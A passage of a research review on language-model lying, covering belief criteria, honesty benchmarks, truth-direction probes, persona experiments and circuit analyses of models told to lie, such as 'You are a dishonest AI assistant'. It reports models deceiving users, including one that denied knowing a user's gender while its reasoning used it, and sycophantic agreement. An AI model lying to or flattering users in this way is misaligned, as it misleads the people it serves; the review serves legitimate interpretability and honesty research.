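The criteria also concern beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be during a conversation, since models can learn from what they read in it. This gap is important for a model told to lie, because a direction could meet all four criteria on ordinary statements even if the model stopped representing the truth as soon as someone asked it to lie.

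### Imagining instead of believing

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, that even if a model represents the world, its representations may not be beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be true, but other representations need not be. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are, but a belief that you are would be defective, however much it helped your confidence in the kitchen.

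Developers first train a language model to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues argue that at this stage the only function of the model's inner states is to help with prediction. A simple but false picture of the world would fulfill that function if it predicted the text well. They conclude that these states are not beliefs, even if most of them happen to be true.

This objection is stronger than the familiar one that language models "only" predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply to the familiar one that we can't tell from a system's goal how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and we track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Likewise, a model might track the truth because this helps it predict text. But Hofweber and colleagues can accept all of this, because they are asking what the model's states are supposed to do.

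Hofweber and colleagues reply that after training chat models to predict text, developers also fine-tune them using human ratings, and the raters can reward truthful answers. If an inner state survives this training because it helps the model answer truthfully, truth may become the standard for that state, which would make it a belief. They acknowledge that raters can only reward answers the raters think are true. But our own senses only show us how things appear, so if this kind of limit meant that models had no beliefs, it might mean that people have none either.

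I think the reply works better for "Canberra" than for "Sydney".

Training for truthfulness mostly shapes how a model answers plain questions. If the model uses the same internal state when told to lie as it does when answering those questions, that state is presumably still a belief, just as a liar keeps his beliefs while lying. But the instruction might instead lead the model to represent a pretend world in which Sydney is the capital of Australia, which would be more like imagining.

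Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a statement. We ask whether the statement is true, and add up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of saying yes and all the ways of saying no:

strength of belief = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose we tell a model to lie and ask whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it gives a probability of 0.02 to "yes" and 0.90 to "no". The formula gives 0.02/0.92, or about 0.02, as if the model were almost certain that Canberra isn't the capital. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't work for models that can lie. They argue that we would need a notion of belief that doesn't depend on the text a model produces to make sense of lying, and they are unsure whether there is one.

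### How experimenters decide what a model believes

Most experimenters just ask the question again without the pressure to lie. Checking the answers for consistency is an older idea. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested whether models gave the same answer to a reworded question, and whether changing one belief also changed the beliefs that followed from it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of honesty built on this idea. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 per cent in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact. The researchers also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. If the neutral answers agree with each other but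 not with what the model said under pressure, they record a lie.

This comparison doesn't depend on the facts. A model that consistently says Sydney is the capital of Australia, but says "Canberra" under pressure, has lied even though Canberra is correct. Sartre's prisoner lied in the same way when he tried to mislead his captors and accidentally gave away his comrade. Ren and colleagues also require that the model intend to be believed. They try to design scenarios that create this intention, but don't check whether the model has it. They exclude silly requests, such as asking the model to say that the Moon is made of cheese, so "Tell a lie" probably wouldn't qualify.

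Smith and Chughtai doubt that all of the scenarios succeed in getting the model to deceive. In one, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. It reads like a scene from a story, so the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

von Klinski and colleagues use what they call the default belief: what the model consistently says as the ordinary helpful assistant, when it has no incentive to lie. They ask each question five times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and keep only questions that the assistant answers correctly. If the model then plays an astronomer from before Copernicus and denies that the Earth goes round the Sun, it is lying by their definition, although the astronomer would be sincere. They chose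 this definition for safety reasons, since a false answer can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for giving it. It makes lies easy to label, but it doesn't show that the assistant's belief is still active while the model plays the astronomer.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave intention out altogether. They define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false in the context where it makes it, and accept any of three kinds of evidence for the belief:

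1. The conversation contains clear evidence of the truth, such as the result of a web search.
2. The conversation pressures the model to say something false, and the model says the opposite after the smallest change that removes the pressure.
3. The model learned the fact in training, because it could not have predicted its training text well without it.

They call falsehoods of the first kind contextual, because anyone can spot them by reading the conversation. They call the rest introspective, because to spot them we also need to know something about the model. "Sydney" is an introspective falsehood. The model answers "Canberra" if we delete "Tell a lie" from the prompt, so "Sydney" meets the second condition. If it also counts as an assertion, it is a knowing falsehood.

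The second condition assumes that removing the pressure doesn't change what the model believes. Smith and Chughtai describe a case where it might. They told Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to make it admit to being Gemini. This difficulty disappeared when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. In the MASK scenarios, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself.

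If they are right, Gemini was being honest when it said it was Qwen. But the three kinds of evidence conflict here. The system prompt is evidence in the conversation that the model is Qwen, while its training and its answers without the prompt suggest that it believes it is Gemini. The instruction "Tell a lie" is a clearer case, because it gives the model no reason to think that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

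### The model that says the sky is green

These standards differ more sharply on falsehoods that come from training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) considers a model that developers have fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, and so be lying. The training may have changed its belief, so that it sincerely thinks the sky is green. Or it may have learned to produce the word "green" as a reflex, without any sense of saying something false.

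Suppose this model says the sky is green whenever anyone asks about its colour, but recommends blue paint to a user who wants to match a clear sky. Ren and colleagues would compare its direct and indirect answers, find them inconsistent, and conclude that it has no belief and so isn't lying. Its default belief, however, is that the sky is green, because the ordinary assistant consistently says so. It's honest by that standard, although von Klinski and colleagues would drop the question because the answer is wrong.

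Hollinsworth and colleagues could conclude the opposite. The model first learned from a huge amount of text in which the sky is blue. If it still predicts that text well, it believes that the sky is blue and says "green" knowing that this is false. The fine-tuning needn't count as evidence for a belief that the sky is green, since a model can learn to say "green" without believing it. But if developers had trained it on thousands of documents about a world with a green sky, its training might provide evidence for both beliefs.

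Cooney and colleagues count a model as lying only if it knows at the time that it is lying. They note that some earlier research only requires the model to believe the contrary in some context. The blue paint suggests that our model does, so it would count as lying by the looser standard even if "green" is only a reflex. We don't yet know whether it is lying by the stricter standard.

Changing the situation might help to distinguish a lie from a habit. Smith and Chughtai give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it whines in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model that says "green" whoever is asking and whatever they already know seems more likely to be repeating a habit than lying. This wouldn't be conclusive, since a liar can also be too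 stubborn or clumsy to adapt.

### Proving a lie already requires detecting it

To test a lie detector on the green-sky model, we first have to show that the model is lying, which means finding evidence that it believes the sky is blue. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, finding a belief that contradicts what a model says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has already exposed, at least in some setting. If a model's belief stayed hidden in every setting, nobody could confidently label its statements as lies.

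Training a belief into a model doesn't avoid the problem. Smith and Chughtai point out that we would still have to check whether the training had worked, using the same methods we would use on any other model. The training sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible.

Such tests still have some value despite the circularity, because evidence for a belief can come from a source the detector doesn't use. Cooney and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. One of their models reasoned that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her words into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. They acknowledge that the method favours detectors that read the written reasoning, because it selects models that reveal their beliefs there.

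When a model is told to lie, it's easy to get independent evidence of what it believes. We can ask for the capital of Australia in a new conversation, without the instruction to lie, and see that the model answers "Canberra". It's harder to show that the model still believes this when it follows the instruction and answers "Sydney". Asking again in the same conversation may not help, because the model might lie again.

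## Is the truth still represented while the model says something false?

Researchers look at a model's activations while it is lying, because asking it the question again can't settle what it believes. If a probe can still recover the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital while the model answers "Sydney", the instruction to lie hasn't erased that fact or replaced it with a false one. The truth would be readable, which is the weakest of the four senses of "knows".

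Whether a probe can detect the truth while a model says something false depends heavily on how researchers fit the probe. The methods come from experiments in which nobody asked a model to lie.

### How to find a truth direction

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The training sentences were built from tables of facts and the model only read them, so it wasn't lying, despite the paper's title. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifiers did better than the model's own predictions, although their scores also correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

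Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without using any labels. They paired each statement x⁺ with its opposite x⁻ and searched for a direction that minimises

L = average of [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + average of [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

where p is the probability of truth that the probe assigns. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the fit from settling on 0.5 for every statement.

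Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe for an arbitrary property can reach the same value of L as a probe for truth. Schouten and colleagues explain that the method might instead find what most people believe, or what a person mentioned in the text would believe. This matters for the role account because such a probe could be detecting the opinions of the character the model is playing.

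Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements and chose simple, uncontroversial ones. Their truth direction is the difference between two averages:

θ = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

A new statement with activations h then gets the probability

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·h))

which is above 0.5 when θ·h is positive and below 0.5 when it is negative. The common alternative is logistic regression. It puts the score w·h + b in place of θ·h, and adjusts w and b until the labelled statements get probabilities close to their labels. When Marks and Tegmark moved a model's activations along their direction, the model became more likely to call a false statement true. So the direction had at least some influence on the model's judgements.

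### The trouble with "not"

Probes fitted on statements like "Paris is in France" often fail on statements like "Paris is not in Australia". Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained this with a simple model of the activations:

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for one with "not". The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses when the statement contains "not".

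For ordinary statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe fitted only on them points along t_G + t_P. For statements with "not", the averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P). How well the probe separates these is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe works on statements with and without "not" if t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false statements with "not" higher than true ones.

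A truth probe can fail on negated statements at one depth of a network and work at another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe fitted on statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on their negated versions, meaning it almost always scored false statements as truer than true ones. At layer 7, t_P, the truth direction that reverses under negation, explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, while t_G, the general truth direction, explained only about 10 per cent. Each explained about a third at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, and t_G dominated by the middle layers.

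Someone who looked only at layer 7 might wrongly conclude that the model has true and false reversed for negated statements. Looking at only one layer can easily lead to the same mistake when a model is lying.

Poulis and colleagues also found that truth is harder for probes to detect when a statement takes more steps to check. Some of their statements gave the number of cities in a list of five that belong to a particular country. A probe fitted on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe fitted on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 when tested on lists of five. Capitals are about the easiest case, so a probe that can detect "Canberra" when the model says "Sydney" might detect nothing when the model lies about a long sum, even if the model had worked the sum out.

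### Reading the answer instead of the truth

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, applied these methods to models told to lie. They showed each model statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked for "True" or "False". One prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment. A second, neutral prompt mentioned neither honesty nor correctness. The third began "You are a dishonest AI assistant and must always be deceptive" and asked for an incorrect assessment.

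Not every model obeyed. These are the percentages of correct answers on statements without "not":

| Model | Honest prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 92 |

Long and colleagues conclude that all the models readily follow deceptive instructions, but their figures support this only for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Mistral-7B still mostly answered truthfully, and Gemma-2-2B performed at about chance level. Even Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B often failed to lie about statements containing "not", answering 32 per cent and 44 per cent of them correctly when told to lie.

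The rest of the experiment used these two models. For each prompt and layer, Long and colleagues trained probes on the activations just before the answer to predict the word that the prompt called for. The probes did this well under all three prompts, best at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves its "factual signal" and that later layers switch the answer.

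A probe can predict a model's false answer from its activations even if the model no longer represents the truth. Suppose the model retrieved the truth at an early layer, computed that it should answer "False", and kept only that word. The probe would do just as well, because the network computes its answer from these activations, so they must contain that word in some form. We could still recover the truth by reversing the probe's prediction, but we could do the same with the model's printed answer.

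To show that a model represents the truth separately from its answer, researchers need a single probe that detects the truth under both honest and deceptive instructions. As the four Canberra and Sydney cases showed, a linear probe can't do this by combining the instruction with the output word. The disobedient answers could provide another test, because when Llama told the truth despite the instruction to lie, it didn't give the word the prompt called for. If a probe still predicted that word, it would be detecting something other than the upcoming answer.

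Long and colleagues also analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is meant to have one clear meaning. The dictionary for Gemma has 16,384 features at each layer. The average features under the honest and neutral prompts were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. The deceptive prompt changed them much more, especially between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. A few features reversed: one at layer 16 was active almost exclusively under the honest prompt, while one at layer 32 responded strongly to the deceptive prompt and not to the honest one.

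Long and colleagues say these features define an "honesty subspace". But each average covers true and false statements together, so it can't show how the model represents the truth of any of them. The features may simply respond to the instruction, or to words like "dishonest" and "incorrectly". Wording alone is less likely to explain the results, because the honest prompt also added words to the neutral one and changed little. Long and colleagues didn't test whether switching any features off would change the answer. All three accounts predict that an instruction to lie will change something inside the network, so these results don't favour any of them.

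### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, came closer to separating the truth from the model's answer. They told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question, then added two sample questions with reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99 per cent to 12 per cent, so it usually lied as instructed.

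Instead of reading the activations before the model answered, Lampinen and colleagues used prefilled answers. They wrote both "Yes" and "No" after questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and read the activations while the model processed that word. For each question they computed

margin = score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer

and added up the results. A negative total means that the probe ranks the answers backwards.

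A truth direction fitted on ordinary questions had a clearly positive margin before the opposite-day instruction. The instruction shrank the margin, and the two examples made it negative, as if the model had begun to represent falsehoods as true.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that the probe may have learned to detect what the model is supposed to say, which differs from the truth when the model is playing opposite day.

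They therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day questions in the training set. The new direction stayed consistent whether or not the prompt reversed the answers, so it can't be tracking the answer the model is supposed to give, which the prompt changes. It also can't be tracking the word "Yes", because "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often.

This is good evidence that the truth stays readable after a model is told to invert it, at least for simple facts. It counts against the idea that the model obeys by imagining a world in which the falsehoods are true. In Marks, Lindsey and Olah's example, the model is more like Alice, who knows about the 2024 Olympics and denies it, than like Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020.

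The result fits the override and contrast accounts equally well, since both assume that the model has the truth available when it computes a false answer. On the override account, the model would have to recognise that an answer is false while choosing what to answer, but the probe detects this after the answer is already there, and often for an answer that the model would not have given. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that, because they read the activations after the answer, they have no straightforward way to test whether those activations have a causal role.

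### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

A model playing Charles Darwin will also say false things, but Darwin believed them. If the role account is right that beliefs belong to the character, we might expect the model's truth scores to follow Darwin's beliefs while it plays him.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with 15 personas on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were historical figures such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They also collected 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. If the model scored all false statements higher when playing a role, scores would rise for both sets.

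The researchers gave the model its persona in several ways, including a detailed system prompt and fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. Both of these worked outwardly. When asked about its name, birthplace or occupation, the model answered in character every time with the system prompt and 98 per cent of the time after fine-tuning.

The truth scores changed much less. Sturgeon and colleagues put them on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Persona fine-tuning raised the score of falsehoods that the persona believed by 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the persona would also have accepted.

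The same test on emergent misalignment shows what a larger change looks like. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. After this training, Llama gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6 per cent of the time. Its truth scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible rose by 0.28, while those for ordinary false statements rose by only 0.01.

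The comparison isn't perfect, because the statements differ as well as the training, but the amount of training doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained an Ada Lovelace persona on as many examples as the misaligned model, about 7,000, her false beliefs rose by 0.17 and the atrocity statements by 0.44. But 0.17 is much more than the 0.05 in the main result, so long training on a role may have a larger effect than that result suggests.

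Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of the persona's outlook and then on the persona's reflections about itself, fell in between. It raised the truth scores of the persona's false beliefs by 0.12. It also lowered the scores of modern facts that people of the persona's era rejected, which the lighter methods didn't do.

The models' behaviour gives the probe some support. Sturgeon and colleagues prefilled a false claim in the persona's voice and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models with persona fine-tuning defended the persona's false beliefs 14 per cent of the time and true statements from the same era 65 per cent of the time. They often withdrew the claim while staying in character. Models with Open Character Training defended the persona's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, and the misaligned model defended its falsehoods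 56 per cent of the time. Within the fine-tuned personas, models were more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.21).

Playing a role did have some effect on the truth scores. Persona prompts generally lowered the raw scores for both true and false statements, but the scores fell less for falsehoods the persona believed than for falsehoods it would have rejected. At layer 56, this difference was 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after persona fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

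These figures are in the probe's raw units, so they can't be compared with the rise of 0.05. They also depend on the probe. When Sturgeon and colleagues retrained it on the fine-tuned model and used the scale from 0 to 1, the difference at the same layer vanished (−0.03). The researchers break the scores down by category only at layer 30, where their probe barely separated true from false in text formatted as a chat. So the model may give some credence to what its character believes, but it's hard to say how much.

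The network seems to store what a persona would endorse separately from what is true. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart was right 95 per cent of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Some of this accuracy might come from differences in style, since a language model wrote the two sets of statements to different specifications. But if the network does keep a separate record of what Darwin would accept, it can use that record to speak for him. It could then affirm the aether as Darwin without finding the truth and overriding it, even though the truth remains readable.

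These results support part of the role account. The model seems to produce what the character would say, but the character's beliefs mostly don't replace the network's own representation of the facts. The "Sydney" case differs from the aether case because nobody in the prompt believes that Sydney is the capital. With no such beliefs to draw on, the model has to get from the truth to a falsehood in some other way.

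Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn and read the activations at its last token, so the probe measured how a model playing Darwin assesses someone else's claim, not how it represents a claim while making it. This is an important limit on what the experiment shows about lying. They say that scoring the claims in the assistant's turn gives similar results, but the appendix they cite for this covers a different check.

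### Truth scores move with the context

All of these experiments assume that a truth direction means the same thing before and after the prompt changes. Schouten and colleagues tested how much earlier text affects truth scores by putting premises before a statement and then scoring the statement. In one example, the premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in the winter there, and the statement answered the question of when New York's days are shortest.

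The probe scores responded to relevant premises, as they should, but also to irrelevant ones. When the probes were fitted on statements without premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often shifted Llama 2 7B's score about as much as a relevant premise did. Including premises in the training data helped, but the shifts from irrelevant text were still 0.4 to 0.8 times as large as those from relevant premises.

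If the truth score for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" falls after the instruction "Tell a lie", it may have fallen only because the instruction is text unrelated to Canberra, not because it asks for a lie. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare the fall with the effect of an unrelated instruction.

Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the activations of Llama 2 13B, moving its representations of premises along a truth direction, towards falsehood. This lowered the truth scores of statements that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the scores of statements that contradicted them. The model apparently uses something along this direction to draw inferences, although they measured the effect on later truth scores and not on the model's answers. This supports the assumption, shared by the override and contrast accounts,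 that the network uses its representation of the truth.

Even asking a model for the truth can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions fitted in the two conditions were nearly perpendicular in the early and middle layers. At some layers, a probe fitted on bare statements did much worse when the question was added. But directions fitted under differently worded questions were close to each other.

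They didn't test an instruction to lie, but their result suggests that if a truth probe stops working when a model is told to lie, the truth may still be readable along a different direction.

Lampinen and colleagues found the largest shifts when they went on to test their refitted direction in longer conversations. In one, from an earlier publication, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both to Gemma as though Gemma had written the chatbot's half.

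The margins for general facts stayed positive throughout, and the model still answered 95 per cent of those questions correctly after either conversation. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin became negative and accuracy fell, from 78 per cent to 0 for chakras and from 86 per cent to 36 per cent for consciousness. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers' labels, which are more contestable for consciousness than for chakras. The result was similar when the researchers held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself.

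In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model is playing roles rather than changing its mind. This is the clearest support here for the role account, because what the direction marks as true depends on who is speaking.

It also seems to conflict with the finding that a model playing Darwin still represents the aether as false. This may be partly because the two studies read activations in different places. Lampinen and colleagues read them at an answer in the model's own turn, where it speaks as the character, while Sturgeon and colleagues read them at a claim in the user's turn. If scoring claims in the model's turn really gives the same results for Darwin, this explanation is wrong.

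How openly the prompt marks the pretence may also matter. When the chatbot's half of the conversation was a science fiction story, drafted by another model, about a civilisation inside the Sun, Gemma's truth scores for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious shifted them somewhat more, but much less than the conversation about consciousness did. The prompt "You are Charles Darwin" also makes it fairly obvious that the model should play a part, whereas nothing in the chakra conversation signals that the chatbot is pretending. "Tell a lie" is more like the stories, since it asks outright for a false answer.

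The truth about chakras may still have been readable when the scores reversed in the chakra conversation. Lampinen and colleagues had already seen one direction reverse on opposite day, and they found another that didn't by adding opposite-day conversations to the training set. This protected the second direction against only one way of making a model say false things, and in other settings it may still track what the speaker is supposed to say. They could check this by adding role-play conversations to the training set as well, then testing the resulting direction on a role it hadn't been fitted on.

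## How does an instruction to lie produce the false answer?

Even when a probe can read the truth from a lying model's activations, the model may not be using it to produce the false answer. Someone who has to name a wrong capital for Australia could think of Canberra and avoid it, or could say the first big Australian city that comes to mind. To find out what a language model does, researchers trace the computation from the instruction to the answer and interfere with parts of it.

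### Three routes to a false answer

True/false questions make lying easy because there are only two answers. A model that has worked out whether the statement is true can lie by reversing the result. An open-ended question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has no opposite answer, so the model has to find a wrong one, preferably one that sounds plausible.

A model told to lie about the capital of Australia could retrieve Canberra, block it, and pick another Australian city. Or it could go straight from "Australia" and "lie" to a typical wrong answer. People often mistake Sydney for the capital, so that mistake probably appears many times in the model's training text, and the model could reproduce it without retrieving Canberra.

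Reversal and exclusion both use the truth, so they fit the override and contrast accounts equally well. The direct route would be a problem for both, because the model would produce its answer without using the truth.

### Reversing "true" and "false"

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, looked for the reversal in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, an 80-layer model from Meta. They used simple statements that a smaller version of the model had judged correctly and confidently. When the model lied about a false statement, it often began with filler such as "That's simple!" before answering "true". The researchers therefore prefilled the start of the answer, for example with "The statement is definitely", and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95 per cent of the time when told to be honest and less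 than 5 per cent of the time when told to lie.

Campbell and colleagues then fitted truth probes to individual attention heads in the honest runs and tested them on the lying runs. In the early and middle layers, some probes still reached 90 per cent accuracy. After about layer 23, some classified most statements the wrong way round, with accuracy as low as 10 per cent. They suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then negates it around layers 19 to 23. But these probes may have learned the output word rather than the truth, as Jayabahu's probably did.

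Patching gave better evidence that these layers matter. The researchers replaced the activations of attention heads in the lying run with those from the honest run, at the last 25 tokens before the answer. Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2 to 63 per cent. They then left one head at a time out of the patch and found 46 that made it less effective when omitted. Patching only those 46, fewer than 1 per cent of the network's heads, raised accuracy to 83 per cent.

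The researchers had chosen the heads using 50 scientific statements and one pair of prompts, but the patch also worked with most other prompts and topics. It was weakest on inventions and chemical elements, where accuracy stayed below 50 per cent with the original prompts. Conversely, putting the same heads' outputs from the lying run into the honest run cut accuracy on scientific statements from 96 to about 20 per cent.

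The model seems to determine how it will answer several tokens before the answer begins. Patching only the last token left accuracy at 9 per cent, while patching the last 10 raised it to 35 per cent and the last 15 to 70 per cent. Judging by the length of the prefilled text, the extra five tokens probably include part of the marker that closes the user's turn.

Campbell and colleagues also erased the information that a linear probe could use to read the truth from the activations, five layers at a time. This affected the model's performance most in layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29, which suggests that the model uses the truth there. They leave open how the reversal works. It could involve a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit, or something to do with the answer word.

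A series of posts on LessWrong, *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* (2024), describes three stages in the same kind of task. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the activations separated by instruction (honest or lying) at around layer 8 and by the truth of the statement at around layer 13. Over the next few layers, the direction from true to false statements in the lying runs turned until it was opposite to the one in the honest runs. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* reports three such stages in a study of 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

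In a small Qwen model that told the truth despite the instruction to lie, the two directions stayed parallel through the last layers. The LessWrong series takes this as a sign that the angle between them can predict whether a model is able to lie. But the last layers also encode the output word, so the directions there would be opposite whenever the model lies, whatever caused the lie. The order of the stages is more informative because it suggests that the model represents the instruction and the truth before combining them.

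### The logit lens

For open questions, researchers can look at which words the model favours partway through its computation. The logit lens takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into word probabilities and applies it at an earlier layer:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the vector at layer l, norm rescales it, the matrix W converts it into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Canberra" had the highest probability at layer 20 and "Sydney" had the highest at the last layer, we would naturally conclude that the model had thought of the truth and rejected it.

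*PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows which information is present at a layer but not whether the model uses it, and that information later layers rely on may not appear among the top words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the middle layers may organise information quite differently from the last one, so converting their activations into words can mislead.

A model can also suppress a right answer without lying. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens to find where models suppress the correct count when counting characters. These are ordinary mistakes, so a trace in which a wrong answer replaces the right one isn't enough to identify a lie.

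### From "lie" to "Melbourne"

Huan and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their prompt, they told the model to give a one-word answer and to lie or deceive the user, then asked it for the capital of Australia. A few template tokens separate the question mark from the answer. They close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and they are the same for every question.

At the question mark, the lens showed "Canberra" with high confidence in the late layers. At one of the template tokens, it showed "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth" with less confidence. At the last token before the answer, it showed "Melbourne", which the model then gave as its answer.

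The true answer appears before the false ones when the prompt is read from left to right, but this order doesn't show that the model thinks of Canberra first and then looks for a lie. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, one layer at a time, and at each layer a token can receive from earlier tokens only what the layers below have computed. The "Canberra" in the late layers at the question mark comes too late to influence the middle layers at the template tokens. The next experiments show that much of the lie is computed in the middle layers. The model may have represented Canberra in an earlier layer in a form that the lens can't show, but this trace isn't evidence that it did.

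Preparing an answer early isn't unique to lying either. When Huan and colleagues asked the question without the instruction, the lens also showed the model's answer several times before the end. False candidates appeared at the template tokens only when the model was told to lie.

To find out whether those tokens matter, the researchers interfered with them and had another language model rate the answers as lies. They averaged the results over 200 examples.

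1. They switched off the MLPs at the template tokens. In layers 1 to 15 this made the model worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. It had little effect on honest answers.
2. They stopped the template tokens from attending to the subject of the question, "Australia". This disrupted lying most at around layer 10.
3. They stopped the template tokens from attending to words such as "lie" and "deceive". The largest effect was at around layers 11 and 12.
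4. They switched off attention at the last token before the answer. The largest effect was at around layer 13.

Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the template tokens as a scratchpad to combine the subject with the instruction to lie, then reads the result at the last token. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly in layers 13 to 23.

The layer numbers make the order of the second and third steps look more certain than it is. The researchers blocked attention in five neighbouring layers at a time, so a group centred on layer 10 shares most of its layers with one centred on layer 11 or 12. The model may read the subject and the instruction in about the same layers.

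None of these interventions altered what the model represents about Canberra. They show that the lie depends on "Australia" and on "lie", which the direct route also predicts. A better test would be to edit the model so that it answers "Sydney" to the plain question, and then tell it to lie. If it lies by exclusion, it should now avoid "Sydney" and might say "Canberra". If it goes straight to a typical wrong answer, it should say "Sydney" about as often as before the edit. "New York" appears among the candidates, which is weak evidence against the direct route, since hardly anyone thinks New York is the capital of Australia.

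Huan and colleagues also searched for the attention heads that contribute most to lying. They used questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when asked plainly and incorrectly when told to lie. They first found the head that reduced lying the most when switched off, then the head that reduced it the most when switched off along with the first, and so on. With 12 of its 1,024 heads switched off, the model gave wrong answers about as rarely when told to lie as it did without the instruction.

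The effect extended to longer answers. The model called Jeff Bezos a line cook from New Orleans when asked for an untruthful answer about who he is. With 20 heads switched off, it said he founded Amazon. *Representations in Motion* (2026) also patched single heads in a study of deception and found the largest effects in layers 13 to 15.

### Do flattery and lying use the same heads?

A model may also say something false because the user already believes it, which researchers call sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* argues that sycophancy and instructed lying use the same attention heads. It compares three tasks, each with two kinds of prompt:

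| Task | First kind of prompt | Second kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
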